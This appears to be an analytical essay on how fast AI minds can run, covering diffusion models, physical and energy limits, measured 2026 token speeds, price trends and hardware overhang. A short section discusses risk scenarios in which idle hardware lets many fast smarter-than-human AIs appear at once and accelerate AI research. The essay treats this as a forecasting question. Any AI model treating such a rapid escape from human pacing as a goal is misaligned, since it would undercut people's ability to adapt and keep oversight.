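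*Diffusion language models* go further by starting with a block of random tokens, or blanks, and revising the whole block several times until it makes sense. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes each, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. The model produces around 1,500 tokens a second for one user on a single H100. The team made it by retraining Gemma 4, which uses 3.8 billion parameters per token. Writing one token at a time, with one byte per parameter, Gemma 4 could produce at most about 860 tokens a second on the same chip. The extra speed comes with some loss of quality.

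Speed depends heavily on the number of passes. *UNIFUSION* (2026) turned the small language model GPT-2 into a diffusion model that writes 512 tokens at a time. It wrote 5,864 tokens a second with 16 passes but only 367 with 256 passes, barely faster than the original's 346. Writing in parallel doesn't guarantee speed. In tests reported in *dLLM* (2026), baseline versions of open diffusion models wrote only about 8 to 25 tokens a second.

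Tokens per second can also be a misleading measure of a diffusion model's serial speed. DiffusionGemma chooses several tokens at once in each pass, so no choice can depend on another made in the same pass. At 1,500 tokens a second and 20 tokens a pass, it makes 75 passes a second. A system that writes one token per pass at 200 tokens a second takes longer to write a page, but it makes 200 passes a second, each of which can build on the last. This difference presumably matters more for a long calculation, which might need more passes, than for an essay, which may lose very little.

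### The size of a fast mind

Another way to speed up a mind is to give every connection its own multiplying circuit, as in a brain, instead of sharing circuits. An engineer who works on AI accelerators proposes such hardware in the discussion under Erdil's post. He estimates that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and could run one or two million times faster than a brain.

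Erdil replies by scaling the design up to 10¹⁵ circuits, which is closer to the number of connections in a brain and would take about 2 square kilometres of silicon. Light needs more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock synchronising the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second. That is about 300 times faster than the brain, which the engineer puts at about 1,000 ticks a second.

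The engineer answers that modern chips don't synchronize all their parts. He would spread the circuits over about 10,000 chips, with each cluster computing one layer and sending its results to the next through optical fibre. He assumes that a 300-millisecond human response takes 187 layers and that signals travel one metre in total.

One metre is far too short for a machine of this size. Dividing 2 square kilometres of silicon among 187 layers gives each layer an area about 100 metres across. Light takes about 340 nanoseconds to cross one layer, but a million-fold speed-up allows only 300 nanoseconds for the entire response. If the silicon were stacked in sheets a millimetre thick, each layer would fit into a cube 2.2 metres wide, and light could cross all 187 in 1.4 microseconds. That would permit a speed-up of about 200,000, if the circuits were fast enough and someone found a way to cool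 them.

If a mind runs *s* times as fast as a person, and a signal has to cross it within a subjective time *t*, the mind can be at most *ct/s* wide, where *c* is the speed of light. For a tenth of a subjective second, this is 30 metres at a million times human speed and 3 centimetres at a billion times. A larger mind could still have a fast core, but the core would have to wait for anything stored further away.

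Cannell describes how distance would feel to such minds. At a million times human speed, light covers 300 metres per subjective second, about as fast as an airliner. A message to the other side of the world and its reply would take perhaps a fifth of a second, which would feel like more than two days. Conversation would be possible only within a building or so. At a billion times human speed, he gives the speed of light as 300 centimetres per subjective second, but the correct figure is 30. This strengthens his conclusion that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a box the size of a desktop computer.

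### Energy and heat

A mind that thinks faster needs more power, unless it also uses less energy per thought. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster, and 20 gigawatts to run a billion times faster.

Present hardware may be less efficient than that. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, roughly what an H100 can do with 700 watts. At that rate, a brain-like mind running a million times faster would need around 700 megawatts. This figure is uncertain because, as a commenter points out, even if simulating a brain took 10¹⁵ operations per second, another program might reach the same answers with far fewer.

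The same commenter thinks heat favours machines. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip, and a brain only about 0.01, so a machine should be able to run the brain's computations at much higher power and therefore much faster. But the processor's figure is for a slice about a millimetre thick, which can lose heat through its face. A solid block of such slices would be much harder to cool.

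Heat is not an obvious obstacle at a million times human speed. Spread through a cube 30 metres wide, 700 megawatts is less than 0.03 watts per cubic centimetre, not far above the brain. At a billion times human speed, the mind must use more power in a much smaller space. Twenty gigawatts in a cube 30 centimetres wide is about 740 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, some 740 times the figure for the processor. Cannell expects such a heat problem, and says these speeds would need much denser and more efficient circuits. So a billion-fold speed-up looks out of reach unless the energy used per thought falls greatly, while a million-fold one would mostly need a different kind of hardware.

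Current language models become much less efficient as they approach their top speed. When Davies and colleagues model Llama 70B on 128 chips, reducing each user's output from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second lets the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt, because many users can share each reading of the weights. With very few users, the main arithmetic circuits are busy at most 1% of the time. This is one reason faster service tends to cost more.

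### Measured speeds in 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at 54 tokens a second in its highest reasoning setting. It has also published readings of 71 and about 45, so differences of ten or twenty tokens a second between models mean little. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and describes a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists medians from Artificial Analysis for some smaller models as of June.

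Figures for specialised chips are harder to trust. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, measured about 500 tokens a second in its own tests on chips made by Groq and Cerebras, two companies that design hardware for fast responses. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, reaches 1,009 tokens a second according to its developer, Inception. AI := Driven (2026), a site that collects such figures, reports an independent measurement of about 655, while the June list has 1,075. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports that Mercury 2's predecessor, Mercury, had already passed 1,000 on standard chips, a speed that had previously required specialised ones.

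| System | Tokens per second for one user | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45–71 | Public service |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53, or about 130 in fast mode | Public service |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | Public service |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | Public service, median |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | Public service, median |
| Llama 4 | 480 | Groq chips |
| Qwen 3 235B | 525 | Cerebras chips |
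| Mercury 2 | 655–1,075 | Diffusion, public service |
| DiffusionGemma | about 1,500 | Diffusion, one H100, no other users |

In his comments, Erdil equates 50 tokens with about 20 words. At that ratio, GPT-6 Astra writes 18 to 28 words a second, about ten times as fast as the advanced typist, and DiffusionGemma writes 600 words a second, about 300 times as fast as the typist. A model that reasons at length before it answers can take much longer over a task than these writing speeds suggest.

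In *LLMs Can Be Faster*, Gwern argues that chat services are a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI could be, since no law of nature limits a machine to one second of human thought per second. The measurements support him at least for modest speed-ups. Claude Opus 5 runs much faster in fast mode than at its standard speed, and the bound for DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows more than a tenfold increase. No speed in the table is close to a million times human speed, which for a typist would be two million words a second.

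## Whether a new ability first appears in a slow system

All the systems in that table benefit from years of work on making language models fast. The first machine to do something new has not had the benefit of such work and may be far slower. If that is the usual pattern, people will see a new ability in slow systems, perhaps for years, before they see it in fast ones.

Limited budgets are the main reason to expect a new ability to appear first in a slow system. Developers who want an ability that no machine has yet usually use all the computing power they can afford, because more nearly always helps. The first system to succeed therefore tends to need most of its developers' budget just to work, which leaves little for making it faster.

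The prices of language models fit this pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running the best model available at each date on three benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. This cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because the record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer, even though the price per token mostly fell. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A high price doesn't prove that a system is slow, since a thousand chips working side by side cost as much as one chip working a thousand times as long. But longer reasoning usually takes more time and costs more money.

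### Chess in 1997

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers were rated only about 2,400 to 2,500 at the time, against roughly 2,800 for Kasparov. A player rated 300 to 400 points lower than an opponent can expect to score between 9% and 15% of the available points. Erdil points out that a program on an ordinary computer could have played at the top human level, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think than its opponents.

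By a rule of thumb among chess programmers, each doubling of a program's thinking time was worth roughly 50 to 70 rating points. An ordinary computer would therefore have needed four to eight doublings, or 20 to 250 times as long, to make up the 300 to 400 points between it and Kasparov. If Kasparov spent three minutes on a move, the computer would have needed between an hour and half a day to find one as good. Deep Blue played by the same clock as Kasparov, so its operating speed was about one. Ordinary computers caught up roughly nine years later, in 2006, when a program called Deep Fritz beat a later world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer. Both better software and faster chips made this possible.

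Erdil brought up chess in response to the claim that whenever people have got AI to do a task, it has done the task far faster than humans. Computers were much faster than people at arithmetic even when they could do nothing else, and AI appears to produce text and pictures much faster than a person could, whatever their quality. One defender of the claim can't think of any machine that is superhuman at a task but slower than a human. Robots are much slower than people at many physical tasks, but they mostly aren't better at those tasks either.

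Erdil calls the claim a tautology. He argues that people say AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans at the usual pace. When Go programs played like decent amateurs, nobody said that AI could play superhuman Go very slowly, although he thinks that would have been just as accurate.

His opponent argues that the claim could have turned out false, and cites correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. Extra time seems to have helped the humans of that era more than the programs, because people study a few promising lines deeply while the programs spread their effort over many poor ones. An ordinary computer of 1997 might also have run out of memory before the extra time helped much. The memory limit is a fair objection to the estimate above, which assumes that every doubling keeps helping. Correspondence chess is less relevant, because both sides get more time,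 whereas in Erdil's comparison only the machine does.

Taken to the extreme, though, Erdil's reading makes it trivially true that abilities start slow. By about 1950, programmers knew how to search a game exhaustively, so in principle they already had a superhuman Go program, but it would have needed something like 10¹⁰⁰ years per move.

To be falsifiable, the claim that a new ability first appears in a slow system must be about rates. Erdil sees some truth in the idea that the computing power a machine needs to match the best people falls steeply, so machines go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. He adds that "far faster" covers very different cases. By his figures, computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplication, but only about 20 times faster at writing.

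### Time to learn and time to test

A system that learns from experience has to do that learning before it can show a new ability, and a slow one might take longer than its makers are willing to wait. This is the best argument that a new kind of mind would be fast from the start. Deep Blue's makers didn't face this problem because they could write most of its chess knowledge into it by hand.

One version of the argument begins with how long a team should wait. Suppose the team has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the computing power that money buys doubles every 18 months. If the team buys its machine *T* years before the deadline, the total amount of computing it gets is proportional to

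*T* × 2^(−*T*/1.5)

This is largest when *T* is 1.5/ln 2, or about 2.2 years. If the team buys a machine much earlier, it will be obsolete for most of its life, and if they wait much longer, it will have too little time to run. So training lasts about two years. If the design needs 20 subjective years of learning, it must run at ten times human speed. If the team must also try a hundred variations one after another, each gets about a week, and the design must run at a thousand times human speed.

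But learning may need far less experience. A three-year-old can already talk and reason about everyday things, and a system that gained three subjective years of experience in two calendar years would run at only 1.5 times human speed. Even a 20-year-old has spent much of their life asleep or watching television, and probably didn't need all of that time to learn what they know.

This argument depends more on the hundred trials than on the 20 years, and the trials don't have to happen in sequence. Instead of running them one after another at a thousand times human speed, a team could run all hundred at once, each at ten times human speed. Either way, the hardware does a thousand times as much thinking as one person would in the same time, so the argument establishes high throughput but not high serial speed.

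Language models show how much learning can happen in parallel. At Erdil's ratio of 50 tokens to 20 words, a model that trains on ten trillion tokens processes about four trillion words. A person reading five words a second without a break would need about 25,000 years to read that many. Developers finish training in months because the hardware processes huge numbers of passages at once, so the short training time reveals very little about how fast the finished model can follow a single line of thought.

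Learning by practice is harder to do in parallel, because an agent has to finish an attempt before anyone can tell whether it worked, and the same is true of testing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs its tests. Each agent gets six attempts at every task in a set of well over a hundred, which makes around a thousand runs. In theory these take about a day, but broken infrastructure and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least a week or two. If the agents were a hundred times slower, the runs alone would take over three months, even with all of them going at once. A developer could accept that for a final test, but hardly for every small change to a design. Developers therefore have good reason to want a system that is not drastically slower than a person for tasks that take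 people hours, though a system a hundred times slower would still be easy to test on a task that takes a person ten seconds.

### Hardware overhang

How fast a new mind runs at first also depends on whether the method or the hardware arrives last. If researchers know the right method years before chips can run it, the first human-level AI runs at about human speed on a machine costing perhaps $10 million or more, and gets faster over the following years as hardware improves. If the chips already exist and only the method is missing, whoever finds it can run the new AI fast, or in many copies, almost at once. A *hardware overhang* is existing computing power that a new kind of AI could use immediately.

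By one simple measure, a computer that can run ten copies of an AI to an acceptable standard has an overhang of nine. In an optimist's estimate of how much this could grow, the first system runs on $100 million of hardware and a government spends $100 billion on more, which gives a factor of a thousand. Programmers also make the inefficient first version of the software a thousand times more efficient, bringing the total to a factor of a million within about two years. But it is hard to see why the programmers would leave such large improvements unmade until their system reached human level, unless the previous version was far worse. It is also much easier to use the extra hardware to run more copies than to run faster ones, because adding chips eventually stops making a single mind faster.

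The overhang could be very large if somebody found a way to learn as efficiently as people do. Erdil puts the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten years of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations. By one estimate from the mid-2020s, that much computing cost around $200,000, so a company with a billion dollars could have paid for it 5,000 times over.

Some people have argued that steady scaling removes the overhang. If developers always build the smartest AI they can, it will need nearly all the available hardware to run, so no single breakthrough can release thousands of fast minds at once. Change will then come gradually, and people will have time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "a pretty bad argument".

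The page's main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for the people living through it but very quick by the standards of evolution. Similarly, an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chips, which would soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to think thousands of times faster than people. There is plenty of room for improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses only as much as a large light bulb. This objection is compatible with a slow start because it concerns what happens after the first system arrives, and it depends on whether that system can speed up AI research.

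The page also argues that training may take far more computing power than running the result, so a great deal of hardware would become free when training ends. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about thresholds. By the usual approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about two. Hardware that trained a model on ten trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore write up to 30 trillion in the next 90, or 3.9 million a second. That is enough for 77,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Writing uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency there would be 7,700 copies. So scaling steadily doesn't prevent an overhang. But the overhang consists mostly of copies, while the page's phrase "fast-thinking AIs" assumes a serial speed that idle training hardware doesn't provide by itself.

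In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the overhang argument as a reason to move quickly. According to the page, his argument was hollow because he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would presumably add to the overhang for any later discovery.

### Emulations may start slow

The argument from training time doesn't apply to a brain emulation, because the person it copies has already done the learning. Engineers could also test an emulation that runs very slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, a five-minute conversation would take a little over eight hours, but it would still show whether the emulation works.

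Its starting speed would depend mainly on whether scanning technology or computing power was the last obstacle. By one estimate, simulating every synapse in real time takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and by another it takes closer to 10¹⁹. The largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s do around 10¹⁸. If scanning were ready today, such a machine could run an emulation at ten times human speed by the lower estimate and at a tenth of human speed by the higher one. (Both assume that the machine can move data around as quickly as it calculates, which for something as densely connected as a brain is generous.)

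If the same money buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, then under the higher estimate the emulation would take about nine years to reach human speed, unless programmers found shortcuts. Its owners might well start it at a tenth of human speed anyway. The designers of a learning system have less freedom to run it that slowly, because each trial would take ten times as long.

### How long the crossing takes

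If abilities do start slow, the time before they become fast depends on how quickly the computing needed for a given task falls. Going from 100 times slower than a person to 100 times faster is a change of 10,000-fold. If the computing per task falls by a factor *f* each year, and the time per task falls with it, this takes

years = log 10,000 ÷ log *f*

The crossing takes four years if the yearly fall is tenfold, and 5.7 years if it is fivefold. At the tenfold rate, a system goes from three times slower than a person to three times faster in less than a year. That would explain why people so rarely notice an AI working at about their own pace.

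Price is the usual stand-in for computing per task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They find that it fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, and they attribute roughly 3-fold of this to better algorithms. To isolate that part, they look only at open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps closer to cost, and then divide by the improvement in hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same estimate and puts the hardware component at about 1.3-fold a year. It notes that training algorithms have also improved at close to 3-fold a year, which makes the estimate more believable.

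| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Years from 100 times slower to 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 3.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 5.5 |
| Software repairs | 4.7-fold | 6.0 |
| Better algorithms alone, science questions | 3.2-fold | 7.9 |
| Better hardware alone | 1.3-fold | 35 |

These rates are less certain than the table suggests. The 90% interval for science questions runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year, so the crossing could take from under four years to about ten. The interval for software repairs, which is based on only 13 data points, includes rising prices.

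Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The crossing would take 2.7 years at the first rate and 17 years at the second. The price of an ability may therefore fall fastest just after it appears, when engineers have had the least time to work on it, though this comparison rests on one benchmark.

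Estimates with other methods disagree widely. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which would shorten the crossing to 3.6 years. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months of that period. At 40% a year, the crossing would take 18 years.

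Much of the difference comes from which prices each study tracks. Epoch AI's researchers tracked the lowest price for reaching a given level of performance, while Zhu's index tracks list prices across the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. The lowest price is the better guide to when a fast system becomes affordable. Zhu's index also measures price per token, so it doesn't account for changes in how many tokens models need for the same task.

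Zhu has no firm answer for the price per completed task. Zhu reported a result in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. In the revision, two of the three main series for completed tasks rise and one falls, and all three are consistent with no change. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model uses per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that measurement to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure either.

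High prices at the frontier have led the philosopher Toby Ord to argue that reasoning models impose a lasting cost on every use, because they improve by thinking for longer rather than by being smarter at each step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that the cost can be significant in the short run but argues that it is unlikely to last, because the price of any fixed capability falls so fast. The data from Gundlach and colleagues support this reply for any given ability. They also suggest that the newest abilities will stay expensive, because developers keep moving on to harder tasks.

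### Cheaper running may mean more copies

The crossing times above assume that a task needing a tenth of the computing also takes a tenth of the time. Whether this is true depends on where the saving comes from. A smaller model requires reading less data for each token, and a model that reasons more concisely writes fewer tokens, so both save time as well as money. Serving more users in each batch saves money but makes every user wait longer. A provider that accepts a smaller profit lowers the price without changing the speed.

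Shrinking profit margins may explain much of the fall in prices. In competition mathematics, prices fell 11.7-fold a year for all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign of growing competition, which would account for a factor of about 2.5 a year here. They also chose the cheapest provider for each model, partly to exclude the trade-off between price and speed. The cheapest providers are unlikely to be the fastest, so these price trends are weak evidence about the speed of the fastest service.

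If improvement were tenfold a year, and half of it, measured in orders of magnitude, went into serial speed and half into running more copies, the crossing would take eight years instead of four. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, enough to run 4.6 times as many agents at their present speed, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI has also estimated that the hardware build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. These estimates don't measure how much faster a laboratory with that many agents would make progress.

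### Agents and people on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared AI agents with human workers in several occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. These figures imply that the agents spent roughly three times as long on each action as people did, and finished sooner because they needed far fewer actions.

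METR similarly reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, largely because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. METR doesn't publish exact times, since these vary with the provider and the setup. (Its *time horizon* measures how difficult a task an agent can do, based on how long a human expert would need. It doesn't measure the agent's own running time.) The human experts in these comparisons have less background on each task than an employee would, so the agents' lead over an experienced employee is probably smaller.

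In most cases, companies that use agents seem to have more speed than they need. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that practitioners said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. Part of that gap is time the colleague spends on other work, so it overstates the difference in operating speed. Voice systems are an exception because they have to keep up with human conversation, and their builders named delay as their biggest problem.

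Agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would, are much slower. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. In *OSExpert* (2026), agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex work in desktop software. They typically look at the screen, make a new plan, perform one action, and start again whenever the screen changes. They also keep retrying difficult steps that have failed repeatedly.

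Slow steps are enough to produce this result even on simple tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents handle individual parts of an interface. With the most efficient ways of reading the screen, the typical agent needed no more steps than a person, but even the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as the human reference. The slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 71.8 seconds per success where a person would have needed three or four. In this case, a new ability did appear in slow systems. A programming agent can write one long piece of text in place of hundreds of human keystrokes and searches, but an agent clicking a button has no such steps to skip.

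These speeds are improving. According to OpenAI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a benchmark of long computer tasks, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scores 72.6% against Sol's 65.7%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that presents the benchmark, sorts the tasks by whether a skilled person needs less than 30 minutes, up to two hours, or longer. Astra's average falls within the human range, but without an average for people on the same tasks, we can't tell whether Astra or a person is faster. The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. Of the tasks that people finish within half an hour, only 11% are easy for agents and 44% are hard.

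Many comparisons of speed leave out work that agents can't yet do well enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

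## What developers and buyers select for

Many of the language models in these comparisons could run faster than they do. Their owners choose the speed, which affects the cost of each token. Developers make a similar choice earlier, when they decide how large a model to train and how long to let it reason. The speed of the designs people use therefore depends on how much speed costs and who will pay for it.

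### How sharing a chip makes tokens cheap

Erdil begins his 2025 analysis with a single chip that answers short requests from several users at once. In each pass, the chip reads all the model's weights once and does two arithmetic operations per weight for every user. Since it can read and calculate at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per pass = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ operations per second)

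Each user gets one token per pass, so the chip time per token is the time per pass divided by the number of users.

An H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes and does about 989 trillion operations a second. For a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters, each pass takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 16 microseconds of arithmetic per user. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost a lone user about $2.65. With 100 users, a pass still takes 4.8 milliseconds, so nobody waits longer, and a million tokens cost less than three cents. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and a million tokens cost just under a cent. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without lowering the cost per token.

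In this simplest case, then, sharing slows no one down until there are about 300 users. Real services slow down much sooner. In the H200 measurements described earlier, 32 simultaneous requests cut each user's speed to about a third. One likely reason is the *KV cache*, the stored results of a model's earlier work on a conversation, which it needs for every new token. All users share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. For the model Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token of text, so fifteen conversations of 8,000 tokens each add about as much data to read as the weights.

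*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of medical language models in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. If cost was proportional to chip time, the chips produced 2.6 times as much output for six times as many requests, so each request ran at about 43% of its former speed.

### Why speed costs extra

According to an older theoretical argument, speed should be cheap. Engineers could halve a matrix multiplication along each of its three dimensions and give the eight pieces to eight chips. Each chip would do an eighth of the arithmetic but handle a quarter of the data. If moving data is the bottleneck, the job would run four times as fast. Using eight times as many chips for a quarter of the time would double the cost. Repeating the split would make the job sixteen times as fast for four times the original cost.

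Erdil argues that nobody sells such speeds because communication delay grows with the number of chips. In his simple model, when a large language model runs as fast as it can, the chips spend about twice as long communicating as reading weights. Each token then takes about three times as much chip time as in the cheapest service.

He thinks even this threefold premium is unrealistically low, because larger batches also require chips to send each other more data. With 100 users per chip and a typical large model, the extra data can add 16 microseconds to each exchange between chips. In a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, that would add about 5 milliseconds per token, more than the roughly 4 milliseconds Llama 3 70B takes to produce a whole token at its fastest setting. A provider that wants speed therefore has to use smaller batches, so fewer users share the cost of each reading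 of the weights.

The simple model fits the 2024 market fairly well. The fastest provider on NVIDIA chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second, compared with the maximum of 234 that Erdil calculates. It charged 90 cents per million tokens, which Erdil estimates was less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

### What speed cost in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell the same model at several speeds, so the price of speed can be separated from the price of quality. In its *Fast mode* guide, Anthropic promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed with no change in quality. The prices below come from that guide, Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

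| Model | Mode | Speed or waiting time | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Batch | No immediate answer | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Standard | 1 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fast | Up to 2.5 times | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 1 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fast | Up to 2.5 times | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Background | Within 8 hours | $24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Background | Within 2 hours | $28 |
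| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 1 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Fast | Faster than standard | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ultrafast | Fastest | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

Paying twice the price for up to 2.5 times the speed is a worse deal than the theoretical one, in which twice the cost buys four times the speed. The deal was even worse in February 2026, when Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, according to Willison's blog entry *Claude* (2026). By June, Anthropic charged a third as much for fast mode on the newer Opus 4.8, with the same promised speed-up. Better engineering, thinner margins or more spare capacity could explain the lower price.

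OpenAI's fastest service runs on Cerebras chips. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54. These "up to" figures describe good conditions. For Sol's ordinary fast mode, for example, OpenAI advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed, or about 134 tokens a second, but its *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers only 80.

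These prices can be used to estimate what a buyer pays to save an hour of waiting. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens at standard speed and $50 in fast mode. At the measured 53 tokens a second, a million tokens take about 5.3 hours, and fast mode cuts this to 2.1. The extra $25 therefore saves a little over three hours, at about $8 an hour. At the original premium on Opus 4.6, the same saving would have cost about $40 an hour. The true cost for Opus 5 is higher than $8, because fast mode also doubles the price of input, and it doesn't shorten the time the agent spends waiting for other software. Even so, it is well below what a programmer in a rich country earns, so fast mode seems worth buying whenever the programmer would otherwise sit and wait.

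### Who needs a fast mind

People who talk to a system are the obvious buyers of a fast one. In experiments that Google published in 2009, delaying search results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds reduced searches per person by 0.2% to 0.6%. The effect was small, but the delays were also far shorter than a chatbot's can be. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists real-time voice, customer support and security response among the intended uses.

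Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines. Slowness adds more time to long tasks, and a tenfold slowdown would turn a day's work into more than a week's, but if nobody is waiting, a buyer can save half the money. Developers can also shorten a long task by dividing it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which raises throughput without making any one of them faster.

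Training by trial and error gives developers a stronger reason to want serial speed. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from 4.9 million games against itself in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At a minute per move, the same training would have taken about 450 days. DeepMind could in principle have run 150 times as many games at once instead, but a game of 200 moves would then have lasted over three hours. Only about twenty rounds of games would have fit into three days, giving the program few chances to use what it learned from earlier games to play better ones.

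Developers also train models to answer faster. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, rewarded short answers when training its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 (2025). The model wrote several answers to each problem. The shortest earned a bonus of half a point and the longest lost half a point, with the rest in between, but wrong answers could not earn a bonus. Moonshot introduced this scoring gradually because it could slow learning at the start. A version trained for brevity solved 60.8% of the problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using an average of 3,272 tokens, which takes about a minute at 50 tokens a second.

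Architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network, can weigh speed directly. Google's MnasNet project (2018) searched for image classifiers to run on phones, and timed each candidate on a real one. It scored them by

accuracy × (measured time ÷ target time)^(−0.07)

Under this rule, a design that takes twice as long must be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to score equally well. The search found a network that was slightly more accurate than MobileNetV2, a leading design for phones, and ran 1.8 times as fast. Like the speed prior, the rule favours fast designs, but engineers chose its exponent to match how much accuracy designs usually gain from extra time.

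All these pressures favour designs that are fast enough for some purpose. None of them requires a mind a million times faster than a person, and most weaken once the wait is short enough.

### Who can use a slow one

Longer reasoning often gives better answers. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero (2025) with rewards for correct answers in the right format and none for length. During training, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training therefore favoured a model that took longer over each problem.

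Users can reverse some of this. Many services let them set an effort level, and Anthropic says that a lower one means less thinking, faster answers and possibly worse results on complex tasks. Suppose a model takes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem carefully and 2,000 to try it quickly. At 50 tokens a second, the careful attempt takes 200 seconds and the quick one 40. Trying quickly first, and carefully only if that fails, takes on average

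40 + (chance of failure × 200) seconds

which is less than 200 as long as the quick attempt fails less than 80% of the time. It also uses fewer tokens. But this only works if someone can check the quick answer cheaply. Otherwise the user has to choose between speed and reliability in advance.

Buyers can also get better quality by spending more time or money on a larger model. In the price table, $40 per million output tokens buys either Fable 5.2 at standard speed or Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its standard speed. On Anthropic's own figures, Fable scores 49.1% on a programming benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0, not far above Opus's 45.5%. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, Fable scores 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. A programmer might reasonably choose Opus for its speed, while a company that wants freelance projects done would probably choose Fable.

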